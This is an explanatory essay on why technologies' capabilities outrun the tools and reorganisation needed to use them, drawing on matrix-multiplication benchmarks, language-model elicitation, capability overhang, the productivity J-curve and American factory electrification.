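# The gap between what a technology can do and the tools needed to use it, and what it implies for AI models

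## What it means for capability to run ahead of tooling

A technology can often do far more than people manage to get out of it. The programming languages, equipment, interfaces, skills or ways of working needed to use it fully may not exist yet, or only a few specialists may have them. Economists and historians have studied the resulting delays in electric power, computing and many other technologies. AI researchers have seen similar delays with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People have repeatedly found abilities in a model well after its developer finished training it. The length of these delays affects when users will benefit from AI. It also matters for safety, because a model that seems harmless in a test today may do dangerous things once someone builds better tools for it.

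### One computer, eleven programs

In a small case from computing, engineers can measure this gap at every step. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on making software fast, timed eleven programs that each multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices (square grids of numbers) on the same computer. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³ arithmetic operations, or about 137 billion. The computer was a rented cloud server with two nine-core Intel chips (a core is a processing unit that can run a program on its own). Leiserson calculates its peak speed from the clock speed, the number of cores and the operations each core can do per clock cycle. At that peak, 836 billion operations a second, the multiplication would take about 0.16 seconds. The simplest program, three nested loops in Python, took nearly six hours.

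| Program | Time (seconds) | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 0.014% |
| C with the loops reordered | 178 | 0.09% |
| + compiler optimisation flags | 54.6 | 0.3% |
| + parallel loops | 3.04 | 5.4% |
| + tiling | 1.79 | 9.2% |
| + parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 12.6% |
| + vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 23.5% |
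| + vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 41.7% |
| Intel's Math Kernel Library | 0.41 | 40.1% |

The change of language accounts for a factor of 18. An interpreter executes Python statements one at a time, whereas a compiler turns a C program into machine code before the program runs.

The three loops give the same answer in any order, but their order affects speed because the program stores each matrix row by row and the processor fetches memory in contiguous blocks. A loop that reads along a row uses everything the processor fetches, while one that reads down a column jumps 4,096 numbers at each step and wastes most of every block. The best order took 178 seconds and the worst took 3,057. Turning on compiler optimisation with a single switch then cut the best time to 55 seconds.

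Up to that point the program had used only one of the 18 cores. Splitting the outermost loop among all of them made it another 18 times faster. The choice of loop was critical, because splitting only the innermost one took 532 seconds, nearly ten times as long as using one core. Tiling and divide-and-conquer both cut the matrices into blocks small enough for the fast memory next to the processor. Computing 4,096 results as a 64 by 64 block takes about 528,000 memory accesses, compared with about 16.8 million for the same number of results in one full row.

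The last large gains came from vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. The chip already had the circuits for them, but the compiler leaves out the newest ones by default because many machines lack them. Adding two more compiler flags nearly doubled the speed. Writing the vector instructions by hand cut the running time to 0.39 seconds, which made the program about 53,000 times faster than the Python version on the same hardware.

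This is an extreme case, and Leiserson warns students that they will not generally see gains of this size. Matrix multiplication is very regular and splits easily among cores. Starting from Python loops also makes the gain look larger, since a Python programmer in a hurry would call a ready-made library instead.

The example helps define three terms. *Raw capability* is what a machine or model can do when used in the best possible way, even if nobody has found that way yet. The server's raw capability lay somewhere between the 352 billion operations a second that the best program reached and the 836 billion that the circuits allow, and it was just as high during the Python run. *Tooling* is the languages, libraries, interfaces, equipment and surrounding software that let people use raw capability, such as the C compiler with its flags or Intel's library. *Reorganisation* is the changes to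 buildings, jobs, skills and procedures that a technology requires before people can benefit from it. A firm whose staff know only Python would have to hire or train people who understand memory layout before it could write the faster programs itself. A delay caused by missing tools can look from outside just like one caused by slow reorganisation, but better software shortens only the first kind.

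New hardware can also reopen the gap. In *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, Schardl (2023) ran the divide-and-conquer program on a newer server with 48 cores and 5.5 times the peak speed. The time fell only from 1.30 to 1.09 seconds, so the program's share of peak dropped from 12.6% to 2.7%. Compiler flags for the newest vector instructions cut the time to 0.82 seconds, and writing those instructions by hand cut it to 0.052 seconds, reaching 58% of peak. Schardl also found that the original lecture had underrated Intel's library on the old machine because it timed only a first call, which is slower than later ones. Repeated calls took about 0.30 seconds. Experts had therefore misjudged how fast their best tool was, even on a machine with a published specification.

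### When a gap begins and when it ends

The *tooling gap* is the time between the arrival of a capability and the arrival of tools that let an ordinary practitioner use it. The *diffusion lag* is the time from then until the capability is widely used. Measuring either requires choosing an end date, which depends on what we count as usable tools or widespread use.

The time people take to use a capable machine or model starts, fairly clearly, on the day it first exists. It could end when the first specialists succeed, when a tool lets ordinary practitioners do the same, or when most of those who could benefit are doing it. In the matrix case, the first of these endpoints comes when an engineer writes vector instructions by hand. The second comes with Intel's library, which gives about the same speed to programmers who have never heard of vector instructions. The third comes when most programs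 that multiply large matrices call such a library.

A technology's first use and its majority use can be decades apart. American factories began running machines from electric motors in the 1880s, but these motors supplied most of the power in US factories only from about 1920. The claims that "engineers used it at once" and that "it took forty years to learn to use electricity" can therefore both be true, because the first measures the delay to first use and the second measures the delay to majority use.

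Which date matters depends on the question. Gains in national output depend on common use, but harm may require only one skilled group that can get a dangerous ability out of a machine. So a long delay before common use is weak reassurance about misuse, and evidence about ordinary users can mislead when the worry is about the most skilled ones.

### Models, harnesses and hidden abilities

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A *base model* has had only this training, and it produces a likely continuation of whatever text it is given. *Post-training* then turns a base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps). A *harness*, also called a scaffold, is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can run a program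 it has just written, read the error message and try again. The term is now common enough to appear in the title of *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), which cites work on generating harnesses automatically. An *open-weight model* has public parameters, so anyone can keep adding tooling to it and it can't be recalled.

A *latent capability* is an ability that a trained model has but has not shown with the methods people have tried so far. *Elicitation* is any method that brings out such an ability, like better prompts (the text a user gives the model), more attempts, tools or extra training.

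A model can have an ability and not show it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives an example. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained clean code, and the gap was wider in larger models. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little. The paper's explanation is that Codex was trained to continue a text in a way that matches what came before, so it tends to follow bad code with more bad code, even if it could do better after a clean prompt. Another possible explanation, also noted in the paper, is that the buggy prompts were unlike the training data, which made the model perform worse.

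Changing only the prompt can make a large difference to how well a model performs. People usually gave GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, a few solved examples in the prompt, and many thought the model was learning the task from them. Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) showed that a well-written prompt with no examples could do significantly better, and suggested that examples often work by locating a task the model has already learned. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

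Developers do not always know what their models can do. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, reproduces a news report of remarks by Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic. According to that report, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could make websites in JavaScript. Amodei added that a company could likewise unknowingly build a model that is very good at cyberattacks.

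### Two kinds of overhang

*Capability overhang* is capability that exists but is not in use. The term is easily confused with an older one, *hardware overhang*. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasting, applies the older term to a situation in which plenty of computing hardware already exists when someone develops the software for powerful AI. As soon as one such system exists, there could then be a great many. The page also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before cheap hardware and the first powerful systems are expensive and rare. In a capability overhang, the model already exists but lacks tooling or users.

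People use the older term inconsistently. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently than before. In a forum discussion titled *Taboo "compute overhang"*, one participant describes a gap in intelligence, with the amount of computing held fixed.

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, was an early user of the phrase "capability overhang". On 28 November 2022, two days before the release of ChatGPT, Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 310* (Clark, 2022), discussed a list of 137 abilities that are weak or absent in small language models and appear rather suddenly in larger ones. Clark pointed out that people knew of these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each. There were presumably others that nobody had thought to test for, and so "today's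 models are far more capable than we think". The list is evidence of what larger models gain, but the overhang depends on the inference that they also have untested abilities, which is plausible but which the list cannot confirm. Clark may have used the phrase before, since the same item describes the overhang as still growing. In March 2023 Clark applied it to GPT-4. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of what the model could do, and so they did not know the full range of possible misuses either.

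By January 2026 OpenAI was using "capability overhang" in a different sense. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report OpenAI published the same month, defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. Osborne (2026), writing as head of the company's programme for governments, describes it in *How countries can end the capability overhang* as the gap between people who take advantage of the tools "and everybody else".

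Clark was writing about abilities that nobody had found, while OpenAI is mostly writing about abilities that its heaviest users already draw on, so the overhang it describes is largely a diffusion lag. The report's main measure fits that reading because it compares heavy and typical subscribers, who differ sevenfold in how much of the model's reasoning they use. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is an imperfect proxy, because it does not capture the true ceiling of the tools. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, and much of the report describes programmes that it offers to governments as the remedy. The gap can still be real, but measuring how unevenly people use known abilities gives little indication of how many abilities remain undiscovered.

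### A missing tool or a missing ability

A machine or model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because its users lack the right tools. Trying better tools can sometimes show which. If the same machine or model then succeeds, only the tools were missing, but if no tool helps, it may lack the ability.

The matrix programs pass this test, since the server stayed the same. GPT-3's arithmetic also passes, because adding a phrase to the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Extra training is harder to classify because it does change them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* proposes a workable criterion. It counts a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task through prompting, through extra training on much less data than the original training used, or through another technique that draws on what is latent in the model "rather than adding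 new capabilities". That last clause nearly assumes what the test is meant to find out, and "much less" has no agreed threshold. A small amount of extra training can reasonably count as a tool, but the argument that the ability was already there weakens as the amount grows, and large-scale post-training may well produce a different model.

Sometimes the tool does the work itself. A language model that gets its sums right by calling a calculator has shown that it can use a calculator, which is a real ability but a different one from arithmetic. One check is to give a weaker model the same tool. If the weaker model does equally well, the tool accounts for most of the performance.

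The test is also lopsided, because one success shows that the capability exists, while a failure shows only that the tools people tried did not work. The weight of a failure as evidence depends on what else is known about the technology's limits. The engineer whose program reaches 42% of peak knows from the chip's specification that the program could run at most 2.4 times as fast. Language models have no such known limit, so the case that a model lacks an ability rests on how hard and how long skilled people have tried to elicit it.

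## Economic theory of why the gap lasts

Somebody has to decide to pay for tooling and reorganisation. Economists explain long gaps mainly by looking at who pays, who benefits and what each party gains by waiting.

Much of this work concerns *general purpose technologies*, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard version of the idea in 1995. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) summarises their criteria: such a technology is pervasive, can keep improving and leads to complementary innovations. A *complement* is anything that makes the technology more valuable, such as software for a computer or workers who know how to use it.

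### Inventors and users who wait for each other

A better electric motor is worth more once somebody has designed machines that use it, and designing those machines pays better when the motor is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the motor costs one firm 8 to develop and the machine costs another firm 8. Together they create 20 in value, which the firms split equally. Each firm gains 2 if both go ahead but loses 8 if it goes ahead alone, so each has a reason to wait for the other. Now suppose the motor costs 11 and the machine 5. The total cost is still 16 and the total value still 20, but the motor maker refuses because its share is only 10.

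Bresnahan and Trajtenberg saw a similar problem among the users. A firm that designs a new machine enlarges the market for motors, which encourages motor makers to improve them. Every other machine maker then benefits from the better motors without paying for the new design. Each firm therefore invests less than would be best for all of them, and both the technology and its applications can arrive too late.

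A company that develops both a technology and the tools needed to use it avoids much of the waiting problem. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that early users reached generative AI through their own Python programs or a developers' website, until OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI owned the model and could build the interface itself. It does not control a hospital's records system or a bank's approval procedure, so the waiting problem is more likely to persist there.

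*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, models the effect of general purpose technologies on a whole economy. In the model, each new technology prompts investment in complements and affects the economy only after enough of them exist. Until then, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. In their 1996 paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, industries adopt the technology at different times, which produces a series of slow and fast phases before growth becomes sustained.

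### Why owners keep old equipment

Even when a better machine and all its complements are on sale, an owner may be right to keep the old one. The owner can't recover the old machine's purchase price, so they should compare its running cost with the full cost of a new machine. Suppose the old machine costs 60 a year to run, while a new one costs 40 a year to run plus 30 a year for its purchase price, spread over its life. The owner keeps the old machine, because 60 is less than 70. A new firm has to buy a machine either way and may well choose the new one, so both technologies can stay in use for years without anyone making a mistake.

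An owner switches to a new machine when the old one wears out or the new one becomes cheap enough. If machines last 30 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, about a thirtieth of the stock changes each year, and replacing half of it takes 15 years. Rapid improvement can lengthen the wait, since a machine bought today may be outclassed next year.

AI software often needs little new machinery on the user's premises, but a firm's experience can slow adoption just as old equipment can. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, argue that established factories owe much of their productivity to accumulated know-how, customised computer systems and routines built around familiar technology. Some of that loses its value when a factory changes its methods, so a start-up has less to lose by adopting AI.

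### The productivity J-curve

A firm that switches to a new technology may look less productive for a while. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that part of this decline comes from how economists measure productivity. Firms that adopt a general purpose technology have to write new procedures, train workers and adapt software. This work is an investment because it pays off later, but national accounts measure much of it poorly or not at all.

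The usual production equation is

Y = A × F(K, L)

where Y is counted output, K is counted capital such as machines, L is labour, and F describes how capital and labour combine. A is *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the quantity of inputs does not explain. The J-curve model adds the missing investment to both sides:

Y + φI = B × G(K, L, U)

Here, I is the year's investment in uncounted assets and φ is the value of each unit. U is the stock of those assets already in use, G is the fuller production function, and B is true productivity. Leaving out φI understates output, while leaving out U understates inputs. Firms have to build the assets before they can use them, so the missing output matters more at first and measured productivity falls below true productivity. Later the missing input matters more, and measured productivity rises above true productivity.

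A hypothetical firm has 100 workers and an output of 100. It assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures, and output falls to 90. The next year, all 100 do ordinary work and produce 115 with the same measured inputs as at the start.

| | Before | Redesign year | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted output | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Uncounted output (the redesign) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Counted inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
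| Uncounted input (use of the redesign) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%. In the redesign year, the firm has only 90 to sell, but it also produces a new way of working, worth 10 if valued at its cost. The next year, it uses that new way of working as an input, which its accounts omit. The table assumes that this input would cost 3 a year to rent, which makes true productivity 1.12. The example also assumes that the redesign was worth what it cost. If it had failed, the ten workers' time would have been wasted and the fall in productivity would have been real.

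Growth rates follow the same pattern. In Syverson's version, which assumes that counted and uncounted capital grow at the same rate, true productivity growth equals

(1 − η) × measured growth + η × (growth of uncounted investment − growth of capital)

where η is the share of uncounted investment in total output. Let η be 5%, measured growth 1% a year and capital growth 4%. If uncounted investment is growing at 20%, true productivity growth is 1.75%, well above the official figure. If that investment later slows to 1% growth, an official figure of 1% overstates true growth of 0.8%.

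Nobody can observe uncounted assets directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer them from share prices. When investors value a firm at more than its counted assets cost, they attribute the difference to uncounted assets and the cost of adjustment. A dollar of research and development capital was associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value, depending on the statistical specification. For computers, an earlier study had found about $12 of market value per dollar, with a standard error of about $4. Syverson uses $10 and calculates that US productivity in 2016 was 3.7% higher than the official level once hardware-related assets are included, and 12.4% higher with software-related ones. The journal version by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, puts the combined figure at 15.9% by the end of 2017.

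Adjusting for research spending changed little. Firms had invested in research at a steady rate for decades, so new investment and the existing stock grew at about the same pace, and the theory predicts little error in that case. The computer figures are less certain because they depend heavily on the $10 multiplier, and share prices also reflect monopoly power and investors' optimism.

### How several missing complements add up

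The J-curve does not show when the upturn will come. In a simple model, the timing depends on how long the technology's complements take and whether people can work on them at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology needs three complements before it raises productivity: software that takes 2 years, skills that take 5, and buildings and legal approval that take 10. The gap lasts 10 years if people work on all three at once, because the slowest takes that long, and 17 years if each must wait for the one before.

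| | Built at once | Built in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original times (2, 5 and 10 years) | 10 years | 17 years |
| Software takes 1 year | 10 years | 16 years |
| Software is instant | 10 years | 15 years |
| Buildings and approval take 5 years | 5 years | 12 years |

AI models already write some of their own tools, so the time needed for software could shrink towards zero. The gap would then almost close for uses where software was the only missing complement. If a use also needs new buildings, new law or retrained staff, instant software saves two years at most and possibly none. The theory therefore predicts very uneven progress, fast in work that people already do entirely on computers and slow in areas such as hospitals or construction.

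The model is too rigid in treating every complement as indispensable. A new firm may do without the building that an old one has to convert, and an AI agent that can operate software made for people may not need a special interface. AI might also speed up training.

Misuse can require far fewer complements. Someone who wants to break into computers does not need legal approval or a retrained workforce. If only good software is missing, the delay in this example is 2 years, and AI can shorten that delay more than any of the others. A dangerous use that needs a laboratory or rare materials would still take longer.

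### Tests in American factories

McElheran and colleagues carried out the most detailed firm-level test of the J-curve for AI, using Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They mostly studied kinds of AI older than chatbots, such as machine vision and predictive maintenance. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22.8% of the roughly 28,500 plants in the 2021 survey reported using any AI. About 43% of plant managers named cost as an obstacle, and 28% had trouble finding a use for AI. About 1% mentioned uncertainty about regulation or standards, so law was not the slow complement in these factories.

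AI use was initially associated with lower productivity. Plants one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for size, industry, management and other technology. Comparing the same firms in 2012 and 2017 gave a loss of around 2%. A third method used differences in AI use linked to whether managers reported a lack of AI expertise. It gave a loss of about 44%, which applies to the roughly 3% of plants in the sample that would not have adopted AI without that expertise.

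The 44% figure is a poor guide to the typical plant. It also depends on the assumption that a manager's view of the plant's AI expertise affects productivity only through AI use. McElheran and colleagues checked this in two groups of plants where that view did not predict AI use, and found that it did not predict productivity either. This supports the assumption but cannot prove it. They referred to "causal evidence" in an earlier abstract of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* on the Census Bureau's website, but disclaimed "definitive 'causal' estimates" in the December 2025 version. The evidence for an early loss is stronger, because they found one with all three methods.

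Later results were better. Firms that used AI by 2017 and were still operating in 2021 had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker. This comparison excludes firms that failed before 2021, including any that failed partly because of AI. The data also do not show when each firm adopted AI or when its returns turned positive, so they support the shape of the J-curve but do not show how long it lasts.

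The study also suggests that the early losses were more than a measurement error. Plants using more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, all signs of disrupted production. The losses fell mainly on plants at least 25 years old, as the argument about accumulated experience predicts. Many of these plants had dropped established management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff, and McElheran and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of their loss. The firm in the worked example builds an uncounted asset during its bad year, but these older plants seem to have been destroying such assets as well as building them.

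### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

All this applies to generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, only if it is a general purpose technology. Baily and colleagues consider whether it will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb made work safer and easier, but its direct contribution to productivity growth ended once every workplace had one. The dynamo, which generates electricity, raised growth for longer because it kept prompting further innovations, including new factory layouts. The microscope improved research itself, which can raise growth for longer still.

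Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. It was spreading, the underlying models kept improving, and people had built new products on them, from programming assistants to software for controlling robots. Much of the evidence for these innovations is individual examples, which show that they are happening but not how much they are worth. In a McKinsey survey they cite, more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

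The comparison is about how long a boost to growth might last and offers little evidence about when it will start. Baily and colleagues expect integration to be slow, as it was with earlier technologies. Their account of earlier AI gives a rough idea of the delay. Internet companies such as Amazon and Google were using machine learning on a large scale by about 2010, but it began to spread among other firms only around 2018. The internet companies had been digital from the start and had less to reorganise.

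### What would refute the theory

Economists can explain away almost any disappointing productivity figure by saying that firms are making investments nobody has measured. A rise in productivity then counts as evidence that the technology works, but a fall doesn't count as evidence against it. The economist Robert Gordon's simpler explanation is that the technology is less useful than its admirers think. Both explanations predict weak productivity figures in the early years, so those figures alone are not evidence for the J-curve.

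Brynjolfsson and colleagues' first calculation for AI tested whether unrecorded investment could explain why slower growth had left US output in 2017 about $107 billion short. Each dollar of recorded AI investment would have needed between $2.70 and $4.10 of unrecorded investment alongside it. They called this "not implausible", given the estimate of about $12 for computers. That estimate is so large and uncertain that AI would also have seemed a plausible explanation for a shortfall several times bigger. They did concede that AI spending before 2017 was too small to explain much of the slow growth in those years.

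Productivity growth slowed in most rich countries after 2004. Syverson points out that measurement error could explain the slowdown only if it began to understate growth by more at around that time. It did not, because correcting for uncounted assets made the US slowdown look larger, at least through 2018.

Few other episodes allow a test of the theory on a whole economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared the electricity and computer eras in the United States and found a stronger productivity slowdown in the computer era, although electricity was more broadly adopted. Two episodes are too few to show how long the dip normally lasts.

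Comparisons between firms could refute the theory more directly. If firms that added AI to their old procedures gained as much as firms that reorganised, a lack of complements would not be holding the technology back. If firms that reorganised still showed no gain years after their spending had levelled off, the supposed hidden assets would probably be worth little. But researchers would have to decide in advance how many years to allow, and the theory does not specify a number.

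## Factory electrification in the United States, 1880 to 1930

Economists often cite the electric motor in American factories as an example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. Factories first used it around 1883, about forty years before the surge in manufacturing productivity of the 1920s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineering journals of the period to trace how manufacturers changed the way they drove their machines.

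### Four ways to drive a machine

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel line shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory. Belts also passed between floors through holes that let fire spread. Workers had to tighten the belts and refill the oilers above the shafts, and a large plant had thousands of oilers.

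Factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. The early motors usually had less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced reliable larger ones in 1885, and owners began replacing steam engines with them while keeping the shafts, belts and pulleys. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way, using power from a dam upriver. A factory no longer had to stand beside its source of power, but its floor layout stayed the same. This was a reasonable way to start, since owners had to change only the power source in a system that everyone knew how to run. However, by 1891 engineers had worked out that electricity was usually more expensive than steam in large factories, though cheaper in small workshops, whose little engines wasted fuel.

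In the 1890s some manufacturers divided the shafting into short lengths, each with its own motor driving a group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors and about a mile of shafting across roughly 40 shops. One department could work overtime without turning the shafts in all the others, and a breakdown stopped only one group. Shafts could also run in any direction. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, and it would have been very difficult to reach them with belts from a central shaft.

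The last step was unit drive, with a motor on every machine and no line shafts. A few manufacturers adopted it before 1900, although most engineers recommended separate motors only for the largest machines. Unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load. The machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so an owner could buy a shared motor for their average load.

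Once the shafts and belts were gone, factory owners could put machines anywhere. They could arrange them in the order of the work, so that materials moved steadily forward instead of back and forth. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, and lights could hang where belts had run. Machines also held a steadier speed because there were no belts to slip. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

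### Why saving energy was a minor gain

Electric drive saved energy. Shafting alone absorbed between a third and three-quarters of a steam engine's power, and a factory that changed to group drive typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product. If fuel was 2% of the cost, using a quarter less lowered the product's cost by 0.5%. Devine puts the whole cost of driving machinery, including equipment and upkeep, at probably about 5% of the total.

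A factory that made 20% more goods with the same building and workers cut its labour and building costs per item by a sixth, which was worth far more than the savings on power. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, would have installed motors "even if they required several times the power" of shafts and belts.

The usual figure for the extra output, 20 to 30%, comes from F. B. Crocker, who summarised manufacturers' reports at a meeting in 1901. Crocker was a professor at Columbia University and a co-founder of the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company, which made motors. One of its engineers said customers had bought motors to save coal and then found other savings nobody had promised them. These people knew the factories at first hand, but they were selling motors or describing their own successful projects. Devine cites no comparison with similar factories that had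 kept steam.

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses state reports on 714 North Carolina cotton mills between 1905 and 1926 to compare mills that electrified with mills that did not. Following each mill over time helps to separate the effect of electricity from lasting advantages such as a good location. In mills that electrified, output per worker rose by about 10% relative to the others, and total factor productivity by about 9%. That is roughly half of Crocker's lower figure, though a cotton mill may have had less use for cranes and a flexible layout than a locomotive works. The estimates would still be too high if mills tended to electrify at the same time as they hired better managers.

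Damron also found that mills running wholly on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Damron concludes that the gain came mostly from reorganising the factory. The state reports contain nothing about layout, so Damron infers this by ruling out other explanations. Extra spindles and horsepower account for little of the gain, and electrified mills were not detectably more likely to run night shifts or make better cloth.

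### Motors and productivity

Across the country, factories installed electric motors well before the productivity gains came. The table uses Devine's figures, with both productivity indexes set to 100 in 1879. The values in the horsepower columns come from applying the electric share to the total capacity for driving machinery.

| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric share of drive capacity | under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
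| Electric drive (million horsepower) | under 0.5 | 4.6 | 15.6 | 33.7 |
| Other drive (million horsepower) | over 9.3 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Output per man-hour | 146 | 167 | 187 | 322 |
| Output per unit of capital | 70 | 59 | 49 | 75 |

Manufacturers more than doubled the electric share of factory power between 1909 and 1919, yet output per man-hour grew by only 1.1% a year. In the 1920s the share rose by a similar number of percentage points, and output per man-hour grew by 5.6% a year. Devine's summary gives growth of 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% after. Those rates match the output-per-man-hour index for 1889 to 1919 and 1919 to 1953, so the later rate averages the rapid growth of the 1920s with growth of only 2.1% a year from 1929 to 1953.

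According to Devine, unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. Nobody collected figures on drive systems at the time, so the evidence for that date is indirect. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses. Drive capacity per unit of capital had barely changed for 30 years, then rose by more than a third in the 1920s, as one would expect if factories were buying the extra capacity that separate motors require.

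Electrification can't have caused all of the long fall in output per unit of capital, although the fall and later recovery look like the J-curve. More than 40% of the fall had happened by 1889, when motors supplied well under 1% of drive capacity.

### Old plant as a cause of delay

The Stanford economist Paul David made this history famous in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David was trying to explain the Solow paradox, the puzzle that computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He argued that electric drive spread slowly because factories designed for steam or water power still worked and replacing them was unprofitable, an explanation that appears again in David and Wright (2003), *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. Putting a motor in an old building full of shafts gave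 the owner only part of the benefit, while building a new single-storey factory meant abandoning a building with years of use left. In the 1920s, when investment was high, many firms built new factories around unit drive.

David and Wright identify causes besides old plant. The price of electricity fell substantially after about 1914 to 1917, as utilities built large power stations and linked them into regional networks. Labour also became expensive. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier, mainly because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer. David and Wright argue that electrification and these changes in employment reinforced each other.

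The argument that old plant slowed electrification fits the horsepower figures well from 1909 onwards but poorly before then. If old plant had been the main obstacle, firms adding capacity should have chosen motors while existing factories kept steam. Yet between 1899 and 1909 non-electric capacity grew by more than 40%, and manufacturers added about as much of it as they did electric drive. From 1909 to 1919 non-electric capacity stood still, so all the growth was electric. In the 1920s non-electric capacity fell by almost a third as owners retired old equipment. Some of the engines bought before 1909 may have gone into extensions of old factories, where the existing shafts favoured steam, so old plant could have mattered somewhat in those years too.

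New cotton mills in North Carolina also adopted electricity sooner than old ones, and after 1915 the large majority opened with it. By 1926, 83% of all mills in the state used electricity and 17% still used steam. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those had bought an old factory, and five were in towns with no electrified mills. In Massachusetts, where the industry was older, mills bought only 41% of their power from utilities in 1929, compared with 77% in North Carolina.

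Damron found other obstacles. Outside the cotton industry, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, but those between 30 and 70 kilometres away were no more likely than those farther off. Corporations were much more likely to electrify than individual owners, mostly because they had more capital.

### Britain and Japan

David and Wright looked at Britain and one other country to see whether the delay was peculiar to America. Many small companies supplied Britain's electricity locally, and large regional networks came late. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6%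 before the First World War, and it grew faster after 1929 than from 1924 to 1929.

Britain had used steam in factories longer than any other country, but its manufacturers switched to electricity quickly once power was cheap. David and Wright see this as the advantage of a follower, which can copy a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. The quick switch is also evidence against old factories and machinery being the main cause of delay.

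Japanese cotton spinners had electric motors by 1903. They mostly used group drive until the mid-1920s, then moved to unit drive as Japanese firms made more small motors. By 1930 the change was more complete in Japan than in the United States, partly because many small factories had never used steam and mechanised with electric motors from the start. Total factor productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew by 2.2% a year from 1908 to 1920, 4.3% in the 1920s and 2.2% in the 1930s. The American rates were 0.2% from 1909 to 1919, 5.3% in the 1920s and just under 2% from 1929 to 1937. David and Wright suggest that the First World War held back American factories, which then caught up in the 1920s. They also acknowledge an older set of Japanese estimates in which growth was slower in the 1920s than in the years on either side.

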